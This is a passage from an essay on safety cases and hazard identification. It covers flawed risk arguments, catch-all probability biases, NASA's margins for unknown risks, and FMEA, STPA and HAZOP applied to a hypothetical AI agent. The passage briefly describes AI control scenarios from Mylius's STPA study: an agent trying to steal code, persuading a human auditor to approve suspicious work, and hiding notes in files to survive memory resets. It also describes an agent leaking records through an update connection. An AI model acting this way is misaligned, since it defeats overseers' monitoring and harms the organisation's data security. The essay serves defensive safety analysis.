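| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 100 in a million | about 101 in a million |

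The possibility of a flawed assessment accounts for most of the risk only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is more than about one in a thousand. If that chance is one in ten, the true risk is about a hundred times the published one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assessors made a mistake. Ord and colleagues give an example with a calculated risk of one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated risk.

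There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Most retractions are for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also get simple calculations wrong, even when they have every reason to be careful. Hospital staff, for example, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

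Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo involved a model error. Its designers understood the relevant physics but left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Their most striking case comes from particle physics. Before an American collider opened, physicists calculated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far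 as evidence of safety, when anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected the argument, though, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

That case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The retraction figures help only with the first point. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what number to use for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and the table shows that the answer depends almost entirely on that number.

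Ord and colleagues point out that a flaw could also mean the risk is lower than calculated, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. This is right for tiny probabilities, and it explains why the formula matters much less for ordinary ones. The bug-fixing agent's listed risk is 1.0%. Even if a flaw in the argument made an incident certain, a one in a thousand chance of such a flaw could add at most 0.1 percentage points, so the company needs to worry about flaws that are far more common than that.

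Frontier developers may have to make much stronger claims. The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues, for example, is a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 1 in 10,000, even ignoring all other sources of risk. A developer could meet that limit only with some protection that still works when the main argument fails. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason. They praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, which argues that any such black holes would decay, and that they would shed their charge only if they did decay. If both claims are wrong, the study argues, the survival of dense stars still shows that dangerous black holes do not occur.

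A missing hazard is only one kind of flaw in a safety argument. The argument for the bug-fixing agent would be flawed if the alarms were missing from the list or if the figure for the reviewers was wrong. An assessor who has already allowed for every kind of flaw should not also add *u*, because that would count missing hazards twice.

### How people fill in "something else"

No formula gives a probability for the catch-all, so somebody has to judge it. The best-known experiment on how well people do this is about a car that will not start. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published it in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and results.

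The researchers showed students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks down a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was labeled "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "All Other Problems". The researchers later gave the task to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

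| Who judged, and what the researchers removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had moved the whole missing share | "Other" as people judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The full-tree figures come from 93 students and 13 mechanics. The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of causes therefore made the whole problem seem less likely, which is a concern for anyone who reads safety cases.

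Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) supports the idea that knowledge helps. It found the same bias, but people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, even though they still did not adjust fully.

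Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around results of this kind. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and different descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description *H* has some support *s*(*H*), roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *H* as opposed to an alternative *K* is

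*s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*K*)).

Suppose "battery" has a support of 4, "fuel" 3 and "something else" 3. The judged probability of "something else" is then 3/10, or 30%. Now replace "something else" with "ignition, starter motor, or anything else", each with a support of 2. The same causes now have a total support of 6, so their judged probability rises to 6/13, or about 46%. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a random death had natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

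The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 1. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1, and proposed extending the theory to cover them.

Another, simpler explanation of the fault-tree result is that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this pattern in five studies and argue that earlier explanations of the fault-tree bias cannot fully account for this pattern. Greater knowledge again reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. An equal share is 14% in a tree with seven categories and 25% in one with four, so people who start from equal shares and barely adjust would not give "other" anything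 close to 61%.

If Fox and Clemen are right, the way a hazard table is divided into rows can change how probable people think unlisted hazards are. Suppose the company splits "the agent deletes customer data" into one row for faulty scripts and another for mistyped commands. The two rows cover the same hazards as the original row, so *u* should stay the same. But the catch-all is now one of five categories instead of four, and people will tend to assign it a lower probability.

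In all these studies the experimenters wrote the categories, whereas a safety team writes its own. Experiments by Charles Gettys, Thomas Mehle and their colleagues around 1980 come closer to that, because they asked people to come up with possible explanations themselves and then judge how likely it was that the right one was among them. People tended to produce incomplete sets and to be too confident in them. Mehle found much the same when he tested experienced mechanics and novices on car faults.

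The obvious remedy of asking people to spell out what "something else" might include can lower their estimate, although support theory predicts that it will raise it. In one of the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a *lower* share than people who had to think of fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare. In further experiments, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they recalled. It would therefore be unwise to ask a tired or inexpert team for ten more hazards and then have them estimate *u*.

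### NASA's allowance for what it has missed

An organisation with a long record can check how wrong its earlier estimates were instead of guessing. NASA has done this for the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) collects analysts' estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight.

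| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement, by a contractor | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data, by another contractor | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | First in-house probabilistic assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope assessments after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

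Managers in the early years were even more optimistic. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues (2011) then applied the latest risk model, which included everything NASA had learned in 30 years, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. They estimated the risk for the first flight at about 1 in 12. The newspaper report gives slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's fatal flight in 1986.

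These reconstructions are also models, and their risk estimates may be somewhat high. If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. But the managers' figure fits the record far worse, since it implies a 1 in 4,000 chance of a loss within 25 flights. The Shuttle's programme manager told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time", according to collectSPACE. That is hard to reconcile with the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35, which was within a factor of about three of the reconstruction. People can learn from failure records that a kind of machine is dangerous before they know how it will fail.

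Benjamin and colleagues measured what NASA had missed by rerunning the reconstruction without the knowledge gained from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so the unknown and underappreciated risks were about four times as large as the known ones. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a ratio of 4 as typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. They suggest about 1 for a familiar technology developed without much time pressure by managers who put safety first, up to 9 for new technology developed in a great hurry, and zero for a system that has completed at least 125 flights or similar cycles and whose risk has levelled off.

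For the bug-fixing agent, a listed risk of 1.0% and a ratio of 4 give a total risk of 5.0%, which the board should refuse. A ratio of 1 gives a total of 2.0%, which the board would barely accept. To pass with a ratio of 4, the company would have to reduce the listed risk to 0.4%.

The evidence for these ratios is rather thin. Benjamin and colleagues compare the early and later records of several rockets, but other ways of estimating the early failure rates give quite different answers. They also count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years of nuclear power. That is 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1 per 20,000 predicted in 1975, but with only three accidents the true multiple could be anything from a little under one to nearly twelve. Almost any allowance is still better than leaving it out, which amounts to setting it at zero.

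NASA's allowance is also not an estimate of *u*, because it would be the same size whether the hazards were unknown or misjudged. Benjamin and colleagues attribute both Shuttle accidents to underappreciated hazards rather than unknown ones. Challenger was destroyed after rubber seals in its boosters failed in the cold, and Columbia was destroyed after foam from the fuel tank damaged the orbiter. Engineers already knew about both hazards but had misjudged how dangerous they were. Benjamin and colleagues think that testing and experience with earlier rockets had removed most of the unknown hazards before the first flight. A newer technology might have a very different mixture of unknown and underappreciated hazards.

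The allowance shrinks with experience, because engineers fix hidden faults as they appear. For the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the total chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights. But changing a system can introduce new faults. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive, more debris struck the orbiter and the reconstructed risk to the crew rose by about 80%. An AI agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months may never build up a record that justifies a smaller allowance.

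Another problem with using a multiple of the known risk is that it implies the unlisted risk halves if the company halves the failure rate of its three safeguards. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by arguing that many safety measures are general. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also protected against damage from micrometeoroids. They accept that the reasoning fails for narrow measures. Better checks for security holes, for example, would do nothing about silenced alarms. Using a multiple also rewards teams for listing fewer hazards, since each omission lowers both the known risk and the allowance for unlisted risk. Benjamin and colleagues therefore say that their ratios do not apply if the assessors have consciously neglected potentially important sources of risk.

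## What hazard identification methods can and cannot find

An allowance for missing hazards, like NASA's, is a fallback for hazards nobody has found. To look for hazards, safety engineers have more than 100 analysis techniques, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), though most analysts regularly use only a few. In each technique, the analyst goes through a list, a parts diagram or a process drawing, and at every point answers a question that might not otherwise have come up. The hazards they find depend on those questions and on how accurately the diagram describes the system.

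At the company with the bug-fixing agent, everyone believes the test environment is isolated, but the agent could send customer records out through the connection that downloads software updates. This hazard is useful for comparing the techniques.

### What prompts a new hypothesis

The simplest technique is a checklist of things that have gone wrong before, or a taxonomy that sorts known hazards into categories. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has published a list of common misses in hazard reviews. One is the place where a relief valve discharges, because an engineer who adds a valve to stop a vessel from bursting may not think about where the contents will go. AI has similar resources, such as the AI Risk Repository and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics for attacking AI systems. Checklists are quick and help inexperienced teams, but they are unlikely to reveal hazards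 that nobody has encountered yet. The item "Try to reach the internet from inside the test environment" would have exposed the company's problem in minutes, but nobody had thought to write it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. Analysts list the parts and write down how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". Because analysts look for hazards by considering how each part could fail, they are likely to overlook harm that occurs while every part is working. They can also overlook combinations of failures, because they usually consider one failure at a time.

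Fault tree analysis goes in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analysts put a harm at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach basic events. They join the causes with "and" if all of them are necessary and with "or" if any one is enough. Suppose the harm is that customer records leave the test environment over the network. That requires the agent to try to send them *and* a way out, which could be a disabled network filter *or* an update connection that accepts uploads. The tree then gives two "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm:

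- the agent tries to send records, and the filter is off;
- the agent tries to send records, and the update connection accepts uploads.

Fault trees handle combinations of failures well, but analysts have to know the harm before they start and think of each branch themselves. The experiment with the car that would not start showed how easily people overlook missing branches.

The chemical industry's standard technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A facilitator and a team of engineers and operators divide the plant drawings into sections and state what each section is meant to do. They then apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each pair describes a deviation, such as "no flow" or "more pressure", and the team brainstorms its causes, consequences and safeguards. The pairs can prompt odd-sounding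 but useful questions. For example, applying "reverse flow" to the update connection leads the team almost directly to the possibility that records could go out where updates should come in.

HAZOP teams are more likely to miss hazards that involve no deviation from the design, or several deviations at once. Guide words direct the team's search, but the team still has to recognize the hazards, and it can agree on a deviation without thinking of its cause. Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* attributed many omissions to the HAZOP search resembling "a heuristic rather than an algorithmic procedure".

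System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which may or may not involve a broken part. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four steps:

1. List the losses that would be unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them.
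2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents.
3. For each command, ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller did not give it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. The answers are "unsafe control actions".
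4. For each unsafe control action, work out the "loss scenarios", which are the reasons it might happen.

In STPA, analysts consider each command in a particular context, so they can find commands that are dangerous even when everything works as designed. The main hazards they miss are those involving something left out of the control structure diagram.

### The test environment under FMEA and STPA

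For an FMEA of the test environment, the safety team would list its parts and fill in a table like this one.

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network filter | A technician leaves it off after maintenance | The agent can reach the whole internet | Check the filter before every test |
| Update connection | The server does not respond | The test stops | Keep a local copy of the updates |
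| Update connection | The server delivers a corrupted file | The agent runs faulty code | Verify every file before using it |
| Activity log | The disk fills up | Nobody can see what the agent did | Raise an alert when logging stops |

If the team scored the filter at 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number would be 108. The team could compare that number with those in the other rows to decide what to fix first. The findings in the table are sensible, and an isolated environment needs all four safeguards. But the table does not include the leak, because no component fails during it. The filter allows traffic to the update server, as its rules require, and the connection carries that traffic.

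The team could still have found the leak with an FMEA if it had described the connection's function as "let updates in and let nothing out". Letting something out would then have been a failure with its own row. A team that wrote only "provides updates" would have had no row prompting it to consider a leak.

For STPA, the team would start with a loss (customer records reach an outsider) and a hazard (records leave the test environment). The control structure has an engineer who sets the filter's rules, a filter that allows or blocks connections, and a tester who starts and stops the agent after reading the log. The team would then ask the standard questions about every command. For the command "the filter allows a connection to the update server", the answers might be as follows.

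| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the filter does not give the command? | The agent runs without a security update |
| What if it does? | The filter allows a connection while the agent is sending customer records through it |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The filter allows a connection before the tester has removed the real records |
| What if it lasts too long? | The filter keeps the connection open after the update has finished |

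The second row describes the leak, and the team now has to explain how it could happen. The filter's rule may check the address of a connection but not its contents. The engineer may have thought of the connection as one-way. The log may record changes to files but not outgoing requests, so the tester would not find out about the leak. Each explanation suggests a fix, such as copying the updates to a server inside the environment and closing the connection.

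STPA does better here because the team has to consider when a *working* connection would be dangerous, but only if the connection is in the diagram. Everyone at the company believes the environment is isolated, so the team might well draw it with no outside connection, and then nobody would ask any of the four questions. An FMEA would fail in the same way because it would have no row for the update connection.

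Somebody therefore has to compare the diagram with the actual system. MacGregor's *Results Matter* describes the same problem at an oil plant. A HAZOP team assumed that the valves were set as the drawings showed, so it never considered the ones that operators had left in other positions.

### How much do teams miss?

To measure a method's completeness directly, researchers would have to follow a system throughout its life and compare what went wrong with the hazards the analysts had listed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead.

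Two contractors competed to supply the same equipment to the British Ministry of Defence, which gave the ministry an unusual chance to compare teams. Both worked from the same requirement and safety standard, and spent almost the same number of hours on the main safety tasks. Independent safety auditors matched up the two teams' hazard lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end, and *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports the results. The halfway figures below leave out some optional features that the project later dropped.

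| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including hazards on neither list | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimate in the last row uses capture-recapture, a technique that biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, tag them, release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags. At the halfway point, contractor 2 had found 22 of contractor 1's 45 hazards, or 49%. If it had found 49% of *all* the hazards, its 33 would imply a total of about 67.5. In general, if the teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards and have *N*₁₂ in common,

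estimated total = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

Halfway through, there were probably 11 or 12 hazards that neither contractor had listed, and by the end there was about one. These estimates assume that the searches were independent and that all hazards were equally easy to find. If both contractors found the easy hazards and missed the same hard ones, their lists would overlap a great deal and the estimated total would be too low, so the final figure is best read as a minimum. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact, because a different auditor matched the lists at the end, and deciding whether "human error" matches "inadequate training" requires judgement.

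Some of the gaps involved ordinary hazards. One contractor listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other listed ventilation but not vibration. At the end, the contractors gave different severities to 12 of the 35 hazards they had both listed, and in two cases one rated as negligible what the other rated as catastrophic. Differences between their designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, explain some of this disagreement. Even so, the two teams disagreed about how bad a hazard was at least as often as they disagreed about whether to list it.

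Other comparisons between teams give a more favourable picture. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had pairs of equally expert teams carry out HAZOPs of the same plant units. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using another systems-based method did poorly, but that their pooled analyses were much better. The researchers had counted some of the risks that participants reported as false alarms, but specialists who reviewed these risks concluded that they might be credible, which suggests that the answer key was also incomplete.

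Comparisons between methods have the same difficulty. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups and had them analyse a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once.

| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
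| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most on both measures, but it also took the longest. Per minute of work, it produced slightly more requirements than FMEA but slightly fewer types. The first column adds up to 100%, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they did, three methods that each led to the same perfect list would have scored 33% each. The column therefore shows which method produced the most requirements, but not how many all three missed. The experiment had only nine group sessions, and its participants had little experience of safety analysis.

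MacGregor compared three real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with analyses of the same plants by Process Flow Failure Modes, a cross between FMEA and HAZOP. The HAZOP teams listed 822 causes of possible accidents, while the analyses by the other method listed 1,682. Two of the HAZOP teams never considered a fire. Teams also tended to assume that they had covered a power cut once they had considered each pump and valve separately, although a power cut can stop many of them at once. At one plant, the HAZOP team listed about as many causes as the other analysis in the first two sections but only 39% and 20% as many in the last two, perhaps because people were tired or the meeting was running out of time.

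MacGregor promotes HAZOP's rival method, and a count of causes gives trivial and deadly ones equal weight. At the largest plant, the rival method found more than twice as many causes as HAZOP but led to only about a third more recommendations. Each method also missed causes there that the other found, with 95 appearing only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in the other analysis. The HAZOP teams found causes that nobody could have found from the drawings, because they depended on operators' knowledge of maintenance and equipment locations.

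Actual incidents provide a more independent test. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 69 incidents, most of them from Finnish process plants, and judged which contributing factors an analyst would have identified beforehand with HAZOP, FMEA or two other methods. They judged 55% of the factors identifiable overall, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and only 33% for management and information factors. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the plant's state were especially hard to find. According to Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, retrospective studies of incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

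Two biases affect these figures in opposite directions. Judges who know what happened may think it was easier to foresee than it was, which makes the methods look better. A hazard that analysts find usually gets a safeguard and then causes fewer incidents, so missed hazards are overrepresented in a collection of incidents. To check for hindsight bias, the US National Academies suggest seeing whether analysts at similar facilities had anticipated the same chain of events. Incident studies can also confuse missed hazards with misjudged ones. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and described hazards that had remained "either undetected or unappreciated".

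A method's score can depend on which list of hazards it is compared with. In Suokas's experiments, as Caseley and colleagues report them, HAZOP scored 89% against the hazards within its scope that any of the methods had found, but 71% against accident reports. A competent team probably finds at least half of the hazards that matter, and a mature analysis may find most of them, but no study can show how many remain. The most consistent result is that a second independent team or method finds something new.

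### Applying the methods to frontier AI

Mylius notes that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. To show what STPA could add, Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent. The agent does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. In the sketch, a weaker but more trusted model rates how suspicious the agent's work is, a human auditor checks doubtful cases, and a team of developers can shut everything down.

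Among the loss scenarios that Mylius derived are the following:

- the developers detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the company wants to finish an urgent project;
- the agent persuades the human auditor to approve something suspicious;
- the agent hides notes in ordinary files, so that it keeps information even after a program resets its memory.

STPA can help find hazards like the delayed shutdown. An FMEA of the monitoring software would probably have missed it, because the software works and the problem is who has the authority to stop a profitable project.

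However, the study demonstrates the method rather than testing it. Mylius started with 18 hazards from an existing threat model and followed one of them, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. The analysis therefore added detailed pathways to a hazard that was already on the list. The original sketch did not aim to be exhaustive, nobody analysed the same system by another method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to the same scenarios. A pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months, provides some evidence of practical value. Google says their analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset.

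Systematic methods take time that a busy company may not set aside. In a hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses over six months and completed eight. Seven were not completed because the participants had no time. Mylius suggests starting with one serious loss and examining only the commands that could lead to it. This saves effort but limits what the team can find.

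Analysts also cannot break an AI model into parts the way FMEA requires. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an AI model with a power grid, whose generators and transformers have known connections and failure rates. A neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system may also fail in ways that no engineer's diagram shows. STPA partly avoids this problem because the analyst can treat the whole model as one controller among several. This is enough to analyze the model's connections and permissions, but it gives little help in working out what the model might try to do.

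Wisakanto and colleagues propose dividing the problem by the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For each aspect, assessors ask what harm it could enable and trace the chain of events between the aspect and the harm to society, working in both directions. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. For the test environment, the affordance "can contact an outside server" would be an excellent prompt for assessors. However, the set of aspects is itself a taxonomy, and nobody has yet measured how complete the resulting hazard lists are.

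Affordances may be what frontier developers most need to be reminded to consider. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to the setting in which it operates. The leak from the test environment shows why this matters. Sending a file to a server takes no dangerous capability, and a test of the model's skills in biology or hacking would not have revealed the open connection.

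Ziosi and colleagues also note that HAZOP and FMEA were developed for bounded, predictable systems and are harder to apply to general-purpose models. HAZOP starts from a statement of what each section of a system is for, which is easy to write for a pipe but hard for a model with a billion users. Databases of AI incidents could help analysts think of new hazards, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain incidents that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most harmful.

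### Do AI assistants widen or narrow the list?

Many safety teams now ask a language model to draft their hazard tables. Mylius thinks systematic methods are well suited to this because they break the work into small tasks whose results people can check. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several studies of such drafts. In a 2023 study, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In a 2024 study of STPA, about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced needed an expert to correct them. A 2025 study of four leading models found that only 19% to 37% of their HAZOP scenarios were valid.

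These models are all well out of date, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. More importantly, the studies measured the quality of the draft, while a company needs to know whether a team with a draft produces a better list than a team without one.

Siddique argues that an AI draft can narrow people's thinking in four ways. It sets the categories in which they look for hazards. It leads them to check the hazards it lists instead of searching for missing ones. It makes them doubt any hazard they find that the AI did not. And because the AI writes drafts quickly, managers allow less time for the whole job. Studies in other fields provide good evidence for some of these effects. In one experiment with 758 management consultants, using AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

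A study of hazard analysis in radiotherapy offers a rough parallel, with a person in place of the AI. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator listed 34 failure modes and sent them to the team for scoring. At a later meeting, the team removed two and added four. The facilitator's list may have been nearly complete, or the team may have spent little time looking for missing failure modes because they had been given a list to score. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second team to write its own list without seeing the first.

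Siddique turns the argument into a formula. Suppose a person working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The person now reviews the AI's draft. Siddique assumes that the draft's categories leave 80% of the possible hazards in view, that 30% of the person's effort goes into looking for new ones, that the person keeps 70% of the finds that the AI lacked, and that only 60% of the usual time is available. Multiplying these gives

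0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10.

The reviewer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is therefore about a tenth of the usual 85%, or 8.6%. The final list contains 65% + (35% × 8.6%), or about 68% of the hazards, which is fewer than the person would have found without help. If the person first makes a list alone and then asks the AI for additions, the final list contains 90%.

Siddique says that the inputs are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique also states that the AI would have to find at least 74% of the hazards before reviewing its draft became as good as working alone, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. The paper gives 88% for independent work, but that figure assumes three people. For one person and an AI, the same formula gives 84%, which can't be right because their combined list would include the 85% that the person finds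 alone.

The advice about the order of work is more reliable than the numbers. Suppose a newer AI finds 90% of the hazards. Under Siddique's assumptions, a person who reviews its draft raises the total to about 91%. If the same person worked separately, and the two made unrelated mistakes, their combined list would reach 98.5%. So a better AI makes the final list longer however the team uses it, but people still add much more if they write their own list before they see the draft. Working separately takes more time, and it helps less if the AI and the person tend to miss the same hazards. A company could test the advice by giving some teams the draft at the start and others at the end, then comparing their lists.

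### Does a systematic method give false assurance?

A completed analysis can look more thorough than it is. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes an FMEA that identified 378 potential failures at one hospital and 184 at another, and concludes that FMEA has a "high capability to identify and analyze all potential failure modes". But the number of failures listed is not evidence of how many were missed. MacGregor complains that clients see a thick pile of HAZOP worksheets and assume the review was thorough, even though many of the entries are duplicates. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a similar warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness.

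This could lead to a worse decision than using no systematic method would. The studies of "all other problems" showed that people tend to give less probability to unlisted causes when the list has more categories. A team that found 40 new scenarios with STPA might therefore lower its allowance for unlisted hazards, although finding so many new ones is, if anything, a reason to raise it.

Mylius replies that without a systematic method it is hard to check coverage. If the company had only workshop minutes that didn't mention the update connection, a reviewer could not tell whether the team had considered it and seen no danger or had never thought about it. With an STPA table, the reviewer can check whether the team answered all four questions for every command. When an engineer later changes the filter, the team can find the rows that depend on it and redo them.

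A full table is evidence that the team asked these questions about every command in the diagram, which is useful and easy to verify. It isn't enough to show that the hazard list is sufficient, because that also depends on whether the diagram matches the system and whether people gave good answers. A safety case should give separate evidence for both. The company could test the answers by having a second team list hazards from scratch, and test the diagram by having an engineer spend an afternoon trying to get out of the supposedly isolated environment.

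## Which error lay behind past accidents and wrong diagnoses

Comparing two teams' hazard lists shows that both have gaps, but not which gaps will lead to harm. After an accident, investigators know which hazard mattered and can search the files for it. They can often find out who had thought of it and what those people believed. The classification procedure can therefore be tried on seven real accidents, and on one feared hazard that proved harmless.

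### A bomb and a bridge

The hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo exploded at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 with nearly twice the highest yield its designers had predicted. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, about 40% of the total, to supply tritium for the fusion reaction, and treated the rest, lithium-7, as practically inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium. Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, later told the historian Richard Rhodes that his colleagues had "missed it entirely", which makes this a generation failure for the people who predicted the yield.

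The decision by the commanders who chose the danger zone and the day of the test is harder to classify, but it looks more like an evaluation failure. They knew that the yield was uncertain, and "the bomb is much bigger than expected" is specific enough to suggest a larger danger zone, whatever the reason for the extra power. They also went ahead after forecasters had told them that the winds were becoming less favourable. The Japanese fishing boat that the fallout reached was outside the zone. I would still be surprised if three independent engineers agreed on how to classify this decision.

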